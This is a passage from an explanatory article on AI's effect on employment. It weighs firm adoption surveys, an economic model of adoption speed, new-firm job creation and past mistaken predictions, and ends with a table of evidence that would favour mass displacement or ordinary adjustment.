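Firms can use AI without becoming more productive. Genre and Parpais found that 67 per cent of French firms with at least 20 staff were using generative AI in early 2026, but only 31 per cent of those users had seen productivity gains. Among all firms, 38 per cent said the main obstacle to doing more with AI was a lack of uses for it. Checking the output can also take up most of the saving. If the analyst in the example needs 50 minutes to correct the AI's work, the hour's work costs about $36 instead of $40, which hardly justifies reorganising the office.

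In Esposito and Zhang's model, slow adoption of AI prevents most of the displacement because firms need time to expand after AI cuts their costs. A sudden jump in AI's efficiency reduces paid hours by 4.6 per cent at once. If the same gain is spread over seven years, hours fall by only a quarter of one per cent and recover after about seven years. The result depends on the assumptions that the gain is limited and that people keep the tasks AI cannot do cheaply, which are roughly what the other side disputes. Both economists work at least partly for micro1, a company that recruits people to help train AI models.

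Lower prices can also bring in new customers. Most people cannot afford a lawyer for a minor dispute, and most small businesses cannot afford custom software. As with cloth, employment grows if sales rise by a larger percentage than the price falls. The new jobs may be in firms that do not exist yet. Between 1982 and 1998, while computers were spreading, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, and existing firms together lost about a million a year. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later employed 42 per cent of workers on payrolls.

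Early evidence for an AI version of this is mixed. Esposito and Zhang cite studies that find 10 to 20 per cent more business formation in industries where AI can help with starting a company. But official figures on jobs created and destroyed at workplaces, up to early 2026, show no relation to AI exposure. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that their model predicts this result, but that it would also occur if AI had no effect on employment.

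Some customers want a person to do the work. People still pay to watch humans play chess, though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. Parents may well want a human teacher, and patients a human nurse, even if software could do much of the work. It is unclear how many jobs this preference protects. Few people earn a living from chess, and bank customers who had valued their tellers stopped visiting branches when the phone became more convenient. The preference probably protects care and teaching better than bookkeeping, where the customer never sees who did the work.

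Sceptics also point out that people made the same claim about earlier machines. The 1964 memorandum said that computers broke the historical pattern, and Leontief said in 1983 that they would take over mental work as engines had taken over physical work. These past mistakes are a good reason to demand strong evidence that a new machine is different, but they don't show that the claim is false now, because a language model can answer a letter that a computer in 1964 could not understand. A horse breeder in 1900 could also have cited seventy years of wrong predictions, since the number of American horses rose throughout the spread of the railways, but motor vehicles later replaced most horses.

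### Evidence that would favour each side

Much of the evidence so far fits both sides, since a slow start to mass displacement and an ordinary adjustment would both begin with fewer openings for beginners. They should diverge in these records:

| Record | Would favour mass displacement | Would favour ordinary adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | Their employment starts to fall as well | It keeps growing, as it did up to June 2026 |
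| Departures from exposed jobs | Layoffs rise | Employers go on shrinking through fewer hires |
| Young people who miss out on exposed jobs | More of them stay out of work or earn less for years | They find other jobs at similar pay |
| The gap in national surveys | It grows towards the gap in ADP's records | It stays small or closes |
| New firms | They grow while employing few people | They add staff as earlier new firms did |
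| New kinds of task | AI takes them over within a year or two | People do them for decades |
| Industries where AI cuts costs | Output rises while total hours fall | Sales rise enough to keep hours steady |

Employment statistics are slow to record new work, because a new firm appears in payroll data only after it hires someone and official lists of occupations take years to include new titles. Esposito and Zhang argue that such statistics overstate displacement for years, and they want agencies to track business registrations and first hires more closely. Official figures can also understate displacement, because they often lag the technology. Levanon's figures for 2023–25 pool three years of surveys and include nothing from 2026.

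Forecasts with dates will provide the first clear tests. Levanon predicts that three occupations will be shrinking by 2029 at the latest, and the five-year period in Amodei's forecast ends in May 2030. A recession before then would make the forecasts harder to judge, because employers often wait for a recession to cut jobs that technology has already made unnecessary.
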